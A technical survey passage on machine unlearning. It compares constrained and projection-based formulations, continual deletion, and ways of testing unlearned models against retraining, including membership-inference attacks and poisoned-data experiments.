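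But more than one model can meet the same threshold. In the three-price shop, once the apple price is 1 euro, the forget loss is $(t-2)^2$ for a pear price of $t$. A threshold of 4 allows any pear price of zero or less, and any price of 4 euros or more. Retraining from zero gives a price of zero. A run that starts with the pear at 2.01 euros would instead climb to about 4 euros, which meets the threshold but still depends on the deleted receipt. We can also choose 4 as the right threshold only because we know the retrained error in this example. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold may depend on the dataset, model size, fraction of data deleted and measure of success.

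### Raising the forget loss while holding the retained loss

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, swap the objective and the constraint. They also split the retained set into adjacent records, which resemble the forget set, and remote records, which do not. Their first stage solves

$$\min_\theta\; -J(\theta;D_f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta;D_{\text{rem}})=J(\theta^*;D_{\text{rem}}),$$

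where $D_{\text{rem}}$ holds the remote records. They leave the adjacent records out because their gradients conflict with forgetting.

With $g=J(\theta;D_{\text{rem}})-J(\theta^*;D_{\text{rem}})$ for the rise in remote loss, the augmented objective is

$$-J(\theta;D_f)+\nu g+\frac{\mu}{2}g^2,$$

and after each step $\nu$ increases by $\mu g$. For an ordinary model the price can go down as well as up. For a model that interpolates, the remote loss starts at zero and cannot go lower, so $g$ is never negative and the price never falls. The method then acts as an ever heavier penalty on retained error. Nothing limits the forget loss from above, so how far it rises depends on the number of steps.

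The second stage repairs the adjacent records. Cheng and colleagues descend the adjacent loss after removing the parts of its gradient that lie along the forget and remote gradients, which keeps the average forget loss constant to first order. They found that constraining the average is not enough. Suppose two forgotten images each have a cross-entropy loss of 3. Repairing similar images could change these losses to 0.1 and 5.9 while the average stays at 3. The model has then recovered the first image, because a loss of 0.1 means it gives the right answer a probability of about 90%.

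To prevent this, they penalise changes in the whole distribution of forget losses. They sort the losses before and after, subtract them pair by pair, and take the root mean square of the differences (the Wasserstein-2 distance). In the example this distance is 2.9, although the average loss has not changed.

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 network sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups, one of which was fish. The forget set was aquarium fish, and the other four kinds of fish were the adjacent records. Accuracy on new photographs fell from 90% to 2.33% for aquarium fish, from 80% to 78.17% for the other fish, and from 85.33% to 81.10% for everything else. A competing method, DELETE, also forgot aquarium fish almost completely, but its accuracy on the other fish was only 2.83%. Without the Wasserstein penalty, accuracy was 14.33% on aquarium fish and 87% on the other fish, so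 the penalty made forgetting more thorough but reduced accuracy on the adjacent records.

### Projected gradients

Projection methods apply the constraint to each step instead of to the final model. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget and retained losses. Among steps of length at most $\rho$ that leave the retained loss unchanged to first order, which one raises the forget loss fastest? Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, write this as

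$$\max_\delta\; g_f^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_r^\top\delta=0,\;\;\|\delta\|_2\le\rho.$$

Split $g_f$ into a piece along $g_r$ and an orthogonal piece,

$$q=g_f-\frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\,g_r.$$

For any allowed step, the piece along $g_r$ contributes nothing, so $g_f^\top\delta=q^\top\delta$. That is at most $\rho\|q\|_2$, and only $\delta=\rho\,q/\|q\|_2$ reaches it.

With $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_f=(3,4)$, the component of $g_f$ along $g_r$ is $(3,0)$ and $q=(0,4)$, so the best direction is $(0,1)$. A unit step in that direction raises the forget loss by 4 to first order. A unit step of plain gradient ascent, in the direction $(0.6,0.8)$, would raise it by 5 but would also raise the retained loss by 0.6. As with the linearised constraint, curvature leaves an error that grows with the square of the step length.

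Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, let the developer demand a forget gain $Q$ at each step and then minimise the damage:

$$\min_\Delta\; g_r^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f^\top\Delta\ge Q,\;\;\|\Delta\|_2\le\rho.$$

For the same two gradients with $\rho=1$ and $Q=3$, the best step is $(-0.28,\,0.96)$. It raises the forget loss by 3 and lowers the retained loss by 0.28, so both losses move in the desired direction. With $Q=4$ the best step is $(0,1)$ again, and any larger $Q$ forces the retained loss up. In general, when $g_f$ and $g_r$ point in similar directions, the retained loss must rise to first order once $Q$ exceeds $\rho\|q\|_2$. Chen and colleagues suggest using such a test to decide when to stop.

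#### Averaged and per-record gradients

Cai and colleagues project against one averaged retained gradient. OrthoGrad, which Shamsian and colleagues tested on speech, uses a separate gradient for each record in a retained batch. When they changed all the weights instead of only small add-on modules, the error rate on other speech was 29.4% with the averaged gradient and 26.9% with separate gradients. The bigger difference was in reliability, with a standard deviation across five speakers of 14.1 points for the averaged gradient and 0.6 for separate gradients.

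Keeping gradients separate takes more time and memory than averaging them. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, OrthoGrad took 2,657 seconds to forget random images, compared with 1,105 seconds for a method that projects averaged gradients. OrthoGrad's full update also includes some ordinary gradient descent on the retained batch.

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate retained gradients. The method keeps the part of the forget gradient outside their span and adds the retained gradient inside it. It measures angles in the optimiser's scaling, because the optimiser can otherwise undo the projection. For example, suppose the retained gradient is $(1,1)$ and the projected step is $(1,-1)$. If an Adam-style optimiser halves the second entry, the step becomes $(1,-0.5)$, which is no longer orthogonal to the retained gradient. On language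 models, adding the projection to the existing method SimNPO improved a measure of how much text the model can reproduce by up to 62% on the forget set and 31% on the retained set.

Cai and colleagues compared several projection methods with retraining on CIFAR-10. They added up the gaps to the retrained model in accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images:

| Method | Random 10% deleted | One class deleted |
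|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| OrthoGrad | 2.05 | 4.70 |
| Projection against the averaged gradient (PCGrad) | 4.08 | 3.70 |
| Geometric-disentanglement unlearning | 6.47 | 18.70 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.75 | 29.18 |

The best method here uses an averaged gradient, so good results do not depend only on keeping gradients separate. It also has a repair step that the other methods lack. It moves the model a short way in the forget direction, computes the retained gradient there, and applies a corrected version of that gradient to the original parameters. When Cai and colleagues kept only the orthogonal forgetting step, the model forgot but did worse on the retained data in every setting, so projection slows the damage but does not remove the need for repair. Small gaps in accuracy also do not prove that the unlearned and retrained models are alike. After the random deletion,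 a membership attack classified 11.61% of the forgotten images as outside the training data when applied to the retrained model, but only 7.88% when applied to the best unlearned model.

### When the retained loss gradient is zero

All these projections use gradients of the retained loss. These gradients are zero when the model interpolates the retained data exactly, so the constraint doesn't restrict the update. Cai and colleagues assume that $g_r$ is nonzero in their formula, and Dine and colleagues note that the retained gradient is close to zero at the trained model.

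In the three-price shop at $(1,2,0)$, for example, a step that doubles the apple price satisfies the loss-gradient constraint but violates the prediction-gradient constraint that Block and colleagues use.

Trained networks usually have small errors left. With squared loss, each record's loss gradient is its prediction gradient scaled in proportion to the error. If every error is nonzero, the two sets of gradients span the same space, so projecting against each retained record's loss gradient separately gives the same constraint as using the prediction gradients. Averaging the loss gradients loses this property. If the model is a cent wrong on the apple and a hundredth of a cent wrong on a retained pear, the averaged gradient points almost entirely along the apple price, and projecting against it barely protects the pear.

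A numerical safeguard can also almost disable the projection. To avoid dividing by zero, Cai and colleagues add $10^{-8}$ to $\|g_r\|_2^2$. If the shop's error on the apple is a thousandth of a cent, its squared gradient is $4\times10^{-10}$, and the formula removes only about 4% of the forget gradient's component along the apple price. A developer whose model fits this closely should use prediction gradients.

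Constraints on the value of the retained loss, as in the first stage of Cheng and colleagues' method, still restrict the model, because zero retained loss means that it interpolates the retained data. But the gradient of the retained loss is zero at interpolation, so it provides no correction until the model has already stopped fitting those data exactly.

### Repeated requests

Deletion requests keep arriving, and each new update can disturb earlier deletions. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) study this problem for language models in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, where the developer no longer has the earlier forget sets. At request $k$, they want to keep the forget loss of each earlier request $i$ near its value when that request was completed.

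Let $a_i$ be the amount by which that loss has moved since then. (Belieni and colleagues call this amount drift, but it is a change in loss, not in parameters.) After an update $\Delta$ it is approximately

$$a_i+g_i^\top\Delta,$$

where $g_i$ is the current gradient of the earlier forget loss. Requiring $g_i^\top\Delta=0$ keeps the total at $a_i$. It stops new movement to first order, but it "cannot correct already accumulated drift".

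Suppose the shop has deleted the receipt for an apple and a pear at 3 euros, leaving the pear price at zero and the forget loss at 4. A later, unprotected update raises the pear price to 0.30 euros, so the forget loss falls to 2.89 and $a_i=-1.11$. If the shop then starts requiring $g_i^\top\Delta=0$, the loss stays at about 2.89. To bring the loss back to about 4, the shop would have to require $g_i^\top\Delta=1.11$, and it would need the deleted receipt to compute the gradient $g_i$.

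Belieni and colleagues' method, COP, stores information about each layer's inputs instead of gradients. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, any change with $\Delta_W x=0$ leaves its output for $x$ the same. COP therefore stores the main directions of the inputs that earlier forget sets produced in each layer, and removes those directions from every later update. If a record's inputs to every layer lie in the span of the stored directions, and every update excludes those directions, the network's output for that record never changes, however large the steps are, because the first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input, and so on.

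Like freezing parameters, this exact protection can leave the model unable to change. In the model $f=abx$, protecting one apple means $\Delta_a=0$ in the first layer and $\Delta_b=0$ in the second, so neither parameter can change. In larger layers the free directions run out gradually. The experiments stored up to 256 directions per request, so eight requests could fill a layer with 2,048 inputs. In practice the protection is only approximate, because COP discards minor directions and the AdamW optimiser alters each update after the projection.

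In the main test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model received five requests, each to forget two TOFU authors. Its utility, a combined score on the remaining authors and general questions, started at 0.599.

| Method | Utility after one request | Utility after five |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.159 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.526 | 0.461 |
| NPO, a variant of gradient ascent | 0.584 | 0.496 |
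| NPO with COP | 0.575 | 0.532 |

COP prevented the collapse under gradient ascent, but utility still fell with every request. This may be partly because COP also projects the retained gradient, so ordinary training cannot repair damage along the protected directions. The results come from a single random seed, and Belieni and colleagues warn against relying on COP alone for legal compliance. The stored directions may also reveal something about the deleted records, since the developer computes them from those records. Periodic retraining removes both the accumulated movement and the need to store these directions.

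### The case against raising the forget loss

The main objection to forget-loss objectives is that a retrained model may predict the forgotten records well. Block and colleagues write that loss ascent "encourages misfitting" the forget set rather than forgetting it. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, a network retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-10 still classified 95.11% of the deleted images correctly, about the same as its 94.38% on test images. When they deleted a whole class, the retrained network classified none of its images correctly, so a high forget loss is consistent with retraining for that deletion but not for the random one.

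Language models show the same problem. On MUSE Books, a benchmark built on the Harry Potter novels, the original model scored 59.4 on questions about the deleted books, and a model retrained without them scored 28.9. SAUL scored 0.77. Choi and colleagues count this as the strongest forgetting of the methods they compared, but by the retraining standard it is about 28 points too low. On a membership measure that is zero for the retrained model, SAUL scored $-16.66$, while a method that scored higher on the deleted books, at 5.67, came closer to zero, at $-2.13$.

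A developer can try to choose a better target level for the forget set. OrthoGrad normally stops when accuracy on the forget set falls to the original model's accuracy on test data. This rule makes sense for random deletions, but developers have no such rule for a deleted class or book without some retraining.

Cheng and colleagues reply that unlearning can have two aims. For privacy, the model should behave like one retrained without the forget set. A developer removing offensive content or social bias may instead want the model to perform as badly as possible on that set, and this is the aim Cheng and colleagues adopt.

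One of their experiments shows why retraining may be the wrong standard there. They trained a language model to separate toxic statements from normal ones, but labelled every statement about LGBTQ people as normal. The forget set was the mislabelled toxic statements. Retraining without them might not help much, since all the remaining statements about this group are still labelled normal. After unlearning, the model classified 14.29% of new toxic statements about the group as normal, down from 78.06%. It also classified fewer of the harmless statements about the group correctly, 85.86% compared with 95.48% before.

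Dangerous knowledge is a similar case. Choi and colleagues reduced a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.1% to 54.2%. Someone worried about misuse wants that low accuracy even if a retrained model could have inferred the answers from other texts.

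The reply is convincing for such purposes, but it does not justify using forget-loss objectives to answer an erasure request. It also means the developer must now test whether anyone can bring the behaviour back. Choi and colleagues say that their protection against small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to adversarial prompts or recovery attacks.

### Matching the formulation to the job

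The purpose of the deletion narrows the choice most, followed by the data still available and how closely the model fits the retained records.

| Purpose | Data available | Fit to the retained data | Formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure request | Most retained records | Exact or nearly exact | Smallest norm with retained predictions held fixed, as in MinNorm-OG |
| Erasure request | Most retained records | Inexact, because training used a norm penalty | Ridge with the same penalty |
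| Erasure request | A small retained sample | Exact or nearly exact | Prediction-gradient constraint on the sample, with a check on other retained records |
| Erasure of randomly chosen records | Forget set and a small retained sample | Small errors on every record | Forget direction orthogonal to each retained gradient, stopping at the test-data level |
| Removing harmful behaviour to a stated level | Forget set and retained records | Any | Lowest retained loss subject to a forget-loss threshold |
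| Removing behaviour that resembles retained behaviour | Forget set, with retained records sorted into adjacent and remote | Any | Highest forget loss with the remote loss held fixed, then repair of adjacent records |
| A series of requests | Current forget set, retained records and stored layer directions | Any | A suitable method from the rows above, with earlier deletions protected by projection and periodic retraining |

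## Comparing a relaxed solution with retraining

MinNorm-OG and competing methods provide no bound on the distance between the unlearned network and a retrained one, so the developer has to measure that distance, at least for a trial deletion or on a smaller network.

### Why one retrained model is not enough

When the three-price shop draws its starting prices at random, each retrained model has a different pear price. Suppose five runs give pear prices of 8, −12, 3, −5 and 11 cents. Their mean is 1 cent and their standard deviation is about 9.5 cents.

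If retrained prices roughly follow a bell curve, a further retrained model would lie within

$$\bar v \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac1k}$$

with 95% probability. Here $\bar v$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $k$ models so far, and $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For five models the range is about three standard deviations either side, or 29 cents. An unlearned pear price of 15 cents is inside it. A price of 42 cents, where the shop's overly hasty schedule for $\lambda$ stopped, is outside.

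With two retrained models, the range would extend 15.6 standard deviations on either side, and with three it would extend 5.0, so almost any unlearned model would pass. Five models is a sensible minimum, and using ten narrows the range to 2.4 standard deviations on either side.

The developer should also check what varies between retraining runs. In *Unmerge* (2026), the random seed sets only the starting parameters, and the order of the data stays fixed. When retraining starts from a fixed pretrained checkpoint, every seed gives the same model and the spread is zero. Even a tiny gap between the relaxed solution and the retrained model would then look important.

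*AI Engram* (2026) handles this better by scoring models retrained with different seeds against each other. Their score, which falls short of a perfect 1, serves as a realistic upper limit for an unlearned model.

### A protocol

1. **Choose the settings without looking at the retrained models.** Alon and Dar use validation images. For privacy, they minimise a weighted sum of the validation error and the gap between the error on deleted images and the error on validation images from the same classes.
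2. **Retrain at least five times on the retained set,** with new starting parameters and a new data order each time. Run the unlearning method several times too, from separately trained originals.
3. **Find the worst retained-fit error.** If 49,999 records fit perfectly and one prediction is wrong by 10, the mean squared error is only 0.002. Compare the worst error with the worst error of each retrained model.
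4. **Compare the complexity measure $R$, but only if the fit holds.** A very low norm may only mean that the model has lost its fit, as with the full linearised step on $abx$. Even with a good fit, a small gap counts as evidence of closeness to retraining only if training favours a low $R$.
5. **Compare predictions on forgotten, nearby and unrelated inputs.** The developer can sort retained and test records by how similar their features are to those of the forget set, and report each group separately.
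6. **Take every measurement on the original model as well.** An unlearned model that ends up further from retraining than the original was has done worse than no unlearning.

Whether an unlearned model appears closer to retraining than the original model can depend on what is measured. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison for 170 unlearned models that handle both images and text. Of these, 132 were closer in accuracy on the forget and retained sets. Only 11 were closer in their internal activations, none by more than 2.2%, and the median model's activations were 13% to 31% further away, depending on the setting.

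Testing the original model also shows whether a test can distinguish it from a retrained one. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines whether an evaluator can miss a deletion even when unlearning is exact, and one of its plots shows little separation between original and retrained models. If a test gives both models the same score, getting that score is not evidence that an unlearned model has forgotten the deleted data.

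### Membership-inference tests

*Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes a basic membership-inference test for whether a record was in the training data. The tester computes the model's loss on each record in two equally large sets, then trains a simple classifier to predict from a record's loss which set it came from. An accuracy near 1 means the losses separate the sets almost perfectly, and an accuracy of 0.5 is about as good as guessing. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), the two sets are the deleted records and test records that the model was not trained on.

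This version can miss large errors because it compares whole populations. Suppose a retrained network has a loss of 0.1 on an easy deleted photograph and 2.0 on a hard one. An unlearning method raises the loss on the easy photograph to 2.0 and leaves the loss on the hard one, which the original network had memorised, at 0.1. These are the retrained network's two losses swapped, so a comparison with test photographs would not detect the errors, even though both losses are far from their retrained values.

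U-LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack, tests each record separately. As *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) explains, the tester trains some models with the record and some without it, then runs the unlearning method. This gives two collections of outputs for that record, one from models that unlearned it and one from models that never had it. The tester then checks which collection a new model's output fits better.

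*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compared U-LiRA with a population test over 5,120 target models. U-LiRA was generally more accurate, even though the population test had the advantage of training its classifier on outputs from the model under attack. However, U-LiRA requires a lot of computation. The original experiment used 256 base models with 40 random forget sets for each, which took far more training than the five retrained models above.

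A successful attack is strong evidence that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one. If an unlearning procedure has an $(\varepsilon,0)$ certificate, no attack can distinguish its output from a retrained model with accuracy above $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ when the two are equally likely beforehand. An attack that is right 60% of the time therefore rules out any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.41. An attack at chance level puts no upper limit on $\varepsilon$, because a better attack might succeed. A useless network that gives every input the same output would also pass.

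An attack accuracy of 0.5 can be the wrong goal. If a developer deletes every picture of a cat, a retrained network has a high loss on all of them, so an attack can easily tell them from test pictures of dogs and ships. The developer should compare the attack's accuracy on the unlearned network with its accuracy on retrained networks, or compare the deleted pictures only with test pictures of cats.

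*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that earlier tests missed a weakness in methods that delete a whole class. A network that has never seen a cat will often classify one as a dog, because dogs look similar. Many unlearning methods suppress the probability of "cat" without reproducing how retraining spreads that probability over the other classes. An attack based on the most similar remaining class can detect this. Compared with the best earlier method, a method that imitates the retrained spread reduced the gap to retraining by 46% on this attack on CIFAR-10 and by 19% on U-LiRA.

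Testers and real attackers also differ in their knowledge of the model and access to it. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that evaluations typically assume an attacker with extensive knowledge, often including the model's internals, while its own attacks use only the model's outputs. If a strong attack fails, weaker versions of it will probably fail too, but a weak attack's failure is little evidence that stronger ones would fail.

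### A poisoned sine curve

Block and colleagues tested MinNorm-OG in three experiments, each with a forget set whose effect is easy to see. In the first, a small network with hidden layers of 300 units learns a curve from 55 points with $x$ between −15 and 15. The 50 retained points lie on $y=\sin x$, and the 5 forgotten points all have $y=1.5$. The network is first trained on all 55 points for 100,000 epochs. Each method then has a fixed number of epochs to remove the distortion caused by the forgotten points, with access to all 50 retained points.

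The score is the largest distance between the network's curve and the true sine curve on the interval. The table gives medians over 20 trials.

| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Middle ten trials at 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 0.64 to 1.24 |
| Ridge | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.87 to 2.12 |
| Noisy descent on retained loss | 3.63 | 2.54 | 1.35 | 0.93 to 3.47 |
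| Descent on retained loss | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 | 1.04 to 2.43 |
| NegGrad+ | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 | 1.54 to 5.07 |
| Ascent on forget loss | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 | 1,200 to 2,600 |

MinNorm-OG has the best median at every length. The methods that mainly descend the retained loss make little progress away from the poisoned fit, as expected from the theory. The figure of 1,700 for ascent is mostly the result of letting it run far longer than a sensible developer would.

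The table has no row for a network retrained on the 50 good points, so it doesn't show whether 0.84 is close to retraining. If 50 points fall at random on an interval of length 30, the largest gap between neighbouring points, or between a point and the end of the interval, averages about 2.7. A network whose output was a straight line across a gap of that size, centred on a crest of the sine curve, would be off by about 0.76. Retrained networks might therefore have errors about as large as MinNorm-OG's simply because the data are sparse, but they might also do much better or much worse.

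The score can also fail to detect a poisoned point that the network still fits. Where $\sin x$ is above 0.66, which is about a quarter of the interval, a curve can pass exactly through a poisoned point and be less than 0.84 from the sine curve there. A score of 0.84 therefore practically guarantees that the network no longer fits some of the five poisoned points, but it may still fit others.

Block and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first 5 trials, then reported results for all 20. They judged the settings by distance from the sine curve, which a developer with a real dataset would not know. They also searched more widely for some methods than for others. At 1,000 epochs, there were three learning rates to choose from for plain descent, while the listed values allow 432 combinations for MinNorm-OG. The other 15 trials limit how much a lucky choice of settings could improve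 the results, but it would have been better to report only those trials.

The best-scoring settings are odd for a method meant to find the smallest norm. At 1,000 epochs, MinNorm-OG applied a shrinking step only once every 200 epochs. The first step removed 30% of the orthogonal piece, the second 9% and the third 2.7%. In the three-price shop, this schedule would lower the pear price from 2 euros to only about 1.23. The comparison is rough because the sine network is nonlinear and the descent between steps also changes it. Still, the good score doesn't show that the network came close to the constrained target.

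### Erasing colour

The second experiment makes red, green and gray copies of each image in MNIST and CIFAR-10. A network learns to predict both the content, such as a digit or an animal, and the colour. The retained set contains every gray copy, and the forget set contains a random 5% of the red copies and as many green ones. Retraining uses only gray images, so the retrained network predicts gray for every image.

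For each method, Block and colleagues tried many settings and plotted accuracy on gray test images against the mean squared difference between 1 and the predicted probability of gray on coloured images. They drew a trade-off curve through the settings that no other setting of the same method beat on both measures. Each point is a median over five trials. This time they included a network retrained on the gray images.

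MinNorm-OG had the best curve on both datasets. But with every method, accuracy on gray images fell much more sharply on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST as the model forgot colour. The amount of data probably explains part of this difference. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the methods could use only 0.1% of the retained set, or 50 photographs, to preserve a ResNet-18's accuracy on ten classes. In the main MNIST comparison, they could use 5%, or 3,000 images, and the task was much easier.

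A developer could reach the ideal point on this plot without removing much from the network, because it has separate output layers for colour and content. Adding a large constant to the score for gray would make the network predict gray for every input. Its accuracy on content would not change, and its earlier layers would keep what they had learned about red and green. There is no reason to think MinNorm-OG does this, but the plot could not show it. A developer could check by comparing a probe on the network's features with the same probe on retrained networks.

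### Relying on colour instead of shape

The third experiment uses only the digits 0 and 1. In the retained set every 0 is green and every 1 is red. The forget set is a random tenth of the digits with the colours swapped. The original network therefore relies on shape, while a retrained network relies on colour. The score is the network's accuracy on training images that Block and colleagues relabelled by colour.

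With 1% of the retained data, roughly 130 images, the median scores over five trials were:

| Method | 5 epochs | 8 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinNorm-OG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Descent on retained loss | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Ascent on forget loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SCRUB trains the network to imitate the original on retained records and to differ from it on deleted ones. SCRUB and NegGrad+ catch up with MinNorm-OG by the tenth epoch, or by the eighth with 10% of the retained data. MinNorm-OG's advantages here are that it is faster and does not need the deleted records.

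This is the most convincing of the three tests because the network has to change what it relies on, not just lose accuracy on the forget set. But individual runs tend either to switch to colour or to fall back on shape. Block and colleagues ran five trials and report the median and the range of the middle three, which leaves out the worst run. A result of 1.00 with a range of 1.00 to 1.00 could therefore include one complete failure in five. That failure rate matters more than the median to a developer who will run the method once.

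All three experiments use networks that take little compute to retrain, so Block and colleagues could have reported the spread between retrained networks for each. They also report no membership-inference results. The experiments are good evidence that MinNorm-OG moves further from the original model than methods that only descend the retained loss, but weaker evidence that it produces the model that retraining would.

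### Agreement on the retained records is not enough

Even before unlearning, an interpolating model agrees with a retrained one on every retained record. Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that an unlearned model can still disagree with the retrained one on other inputs, even after the unlearning method has succeeded on the forget set. The method they analyse trains on the retained records with their true labels and on the deleted records with random labels.

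The model is logistic regression with at least as many parameters as records. It turns a weighted sum of the inputs, called the score, into a probability, and a score of zero means 50%. The deleted records get random yes-or-no labels, which average one half, so training pushes their scores to zero. The retained records keep their true labels, which keep their scores where retraining would put them. With a vanishingly small penalty on large parameters, the average result of training to convergence satisfies both conditions.

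Now take a new input that is a combination of retained and deleted inputs, $x = X_r^\top v_r + X_f^\top v_f$, where the rows of $X_r$ and $X_f$ are the retained and deleted inputs. The score is linear, so it is the same combination of their scores. The retained part agrees with retraining, and the deleted part contributes zero. If the retrained model $\theta_{\text{re}}$ is the smallest-norm fit, this gives

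$$\theta_{\text{un}}^\top x = \theta_{\text{re}}^\top x - \theta_{\text{re}}^\top X_f^\top v_f.$$

Suppose a shop predicts whether customers will return. A retained customer has the input $(1,0,0)$ and a score of 1, or a 73% probability of returning. A deleted customer has the input $(1,1,0)$. Retraining gives weights of $(1,0,0)$. Unlearning with random labels forces the deleted customer's score to zero, so the weights become $(1,-1,0)$. Both models give the retained customer 73%, but for a new customer with the input $(0,1,0)$, the retrained model gives 50% and the unlearned model gives 27%.

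The error comes from the random labels, since retraining would have given the deleted customer a score of 1. In this linear model, the projection used by Block and colleagues would return $(1,0,0)$ and agree with retraining on every input. No theorem guarantees this agreement in a deep network, so the developer has to test inputs outside the retained set.

Dolgova and Stich also show that the damage is greatest on retained records close to the deleted ones. In linear regression with more records than parameters, when gradient ascent is run on one deleted record, the extra squared error on a retained record is proportional to the square of its inner product with the deleted one, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If all inputs have the same length and that term is ignored, a retained record with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one has 81 times as much extra error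 as a record with a similarity of 0.1.

To test this on a real network, they deleted half the couch pictures from CIFAR-100 and compared unlearning with retraining on a ResNet-56 over five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Influence step | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
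| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| AMUN | 94.3 | 87.0 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

The influence step looks almost perfect on the retained set as a whole, but it misclassifies a quarter of the retained couches. Couches are only about half a percent of the retained images, so these errors barely affect the overall figure. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tested AMUN, which fine-tunes on slightly altered copies of the deleted images, on a random 10% of CIFAR-10, where even strong membership attacks did no better than guessing. But when half a class is deleted, AMUN's result on the deleted images is 20 points away from the retrained model's.

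The last row is Dolgova and Stich's own method. They train a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones and use its predictions as labels for the deleted images. The retained images need to be similar, because with 1,000 randomly chosen images the unlearned network's accuracy on deleted couches fell to 20.0%. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

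Some of these gaps are within the variation between retrained networks. Accuracy on new couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the five retrained networks, so a sixth could plausibly score between about 34% and 65%. The local teacher's 43.0% is well inside that range. On retained couches the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so the local teacher's gap of about 2 points is real, though small. On deleted couches the local teacher's average is inside the range for a retrained network, about 38% to 57%, but its runs have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so about a third of them would fall outside.

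### Wider networks

Alon and Dar varied the width of three kinds of image network from 1% to 100% of the standard number of channels. ResNet-18 fitted all of its CIFAR-10 training images once its width reached about 20% of the standard. They tested three unlearning methods, including SCRUB, both for privacy and for removing a bias by making the error on the deleted images as high as possible.

Overparameterised networks best balanced each of the two aims with accuracy on new images. Some narrow networks also did well on privacy, but only because they had never memorised the deleted images, so there was little to remove.

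One of the three methods uses only retained data and penalises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which makes it the method in the study most similar to MinNorm-OG. It failed to remove bias in wide networks, but that failure does not count against it under the retraining standard.

Alon and Dar explain the advantage of width by mapping how networks classify the space between images. They took 300 flat slices of this space, each through one deleted and two retained images, and compared the predicted class at 5,625 points per slice before and after unlearning. Wide networks were better at changing their predictions near the deleted images while keeping them elsewhere.

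This fits the couch results, but if the changes are concentrated near deleted images, any mistakes will be too, and they will barely affect the average accuracy. Alon and Dar's membership test uses only the losses, so it would not detect these mistakes either. Developers of wide networks therefore have more reason to test the model separately on records near the deleted ones.

### Poisoned data in practice

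Block and colleagues' sine experiment is a mild case of data poisoning, because the developer knows every bad point and the network is tiny. Results on ordinary networks are less encouraging. Pawelczyk et al. (2025) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that unlearning methods for deep networks show some promise for removing poisoned data but "currently provide limited benefit over retraining". They call for more varied tests, to avoid false confidence in methods without provable guarantees.

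*MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the developer has identified all the poisoned records, and finds that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. For example, when CIFAR-10 contained wrong labels, the PGU method maintained a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on test images with 2,500 records to unlearn, but not with 5,000.

Poisoning is useful for testing deletion, even for a developer who expects only privacy requests. The developer plants records with a known effect, trains the model, deletes those records and checks whether the effect is gone. Retraining without the planted records shows what the result should be. MinNorm-OG still needs to be tested this way on a large network.

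### Comparisons on larger models

Few studies have the resources to retrain a large model repeatedly. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses independent retrained references for each of 45 combinations of language model and random seed to judge 820 unlearning candidates. Because each combination needs its own retraining, it uses small and medium-sized open models and leaves larger ones to future work.

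*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares three methods with retraining on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, after deleting 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. For each question, it measures the probability the model assigns to wrong answers relative to the right one. It then computes the divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions of this ratio, which is zero if the distributions are identical.

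| Method | Divergence from retraining | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EASE | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.078 |
| ULD | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.132 |
| SimNPO | 0.268 | 0.164 to 0.610 |

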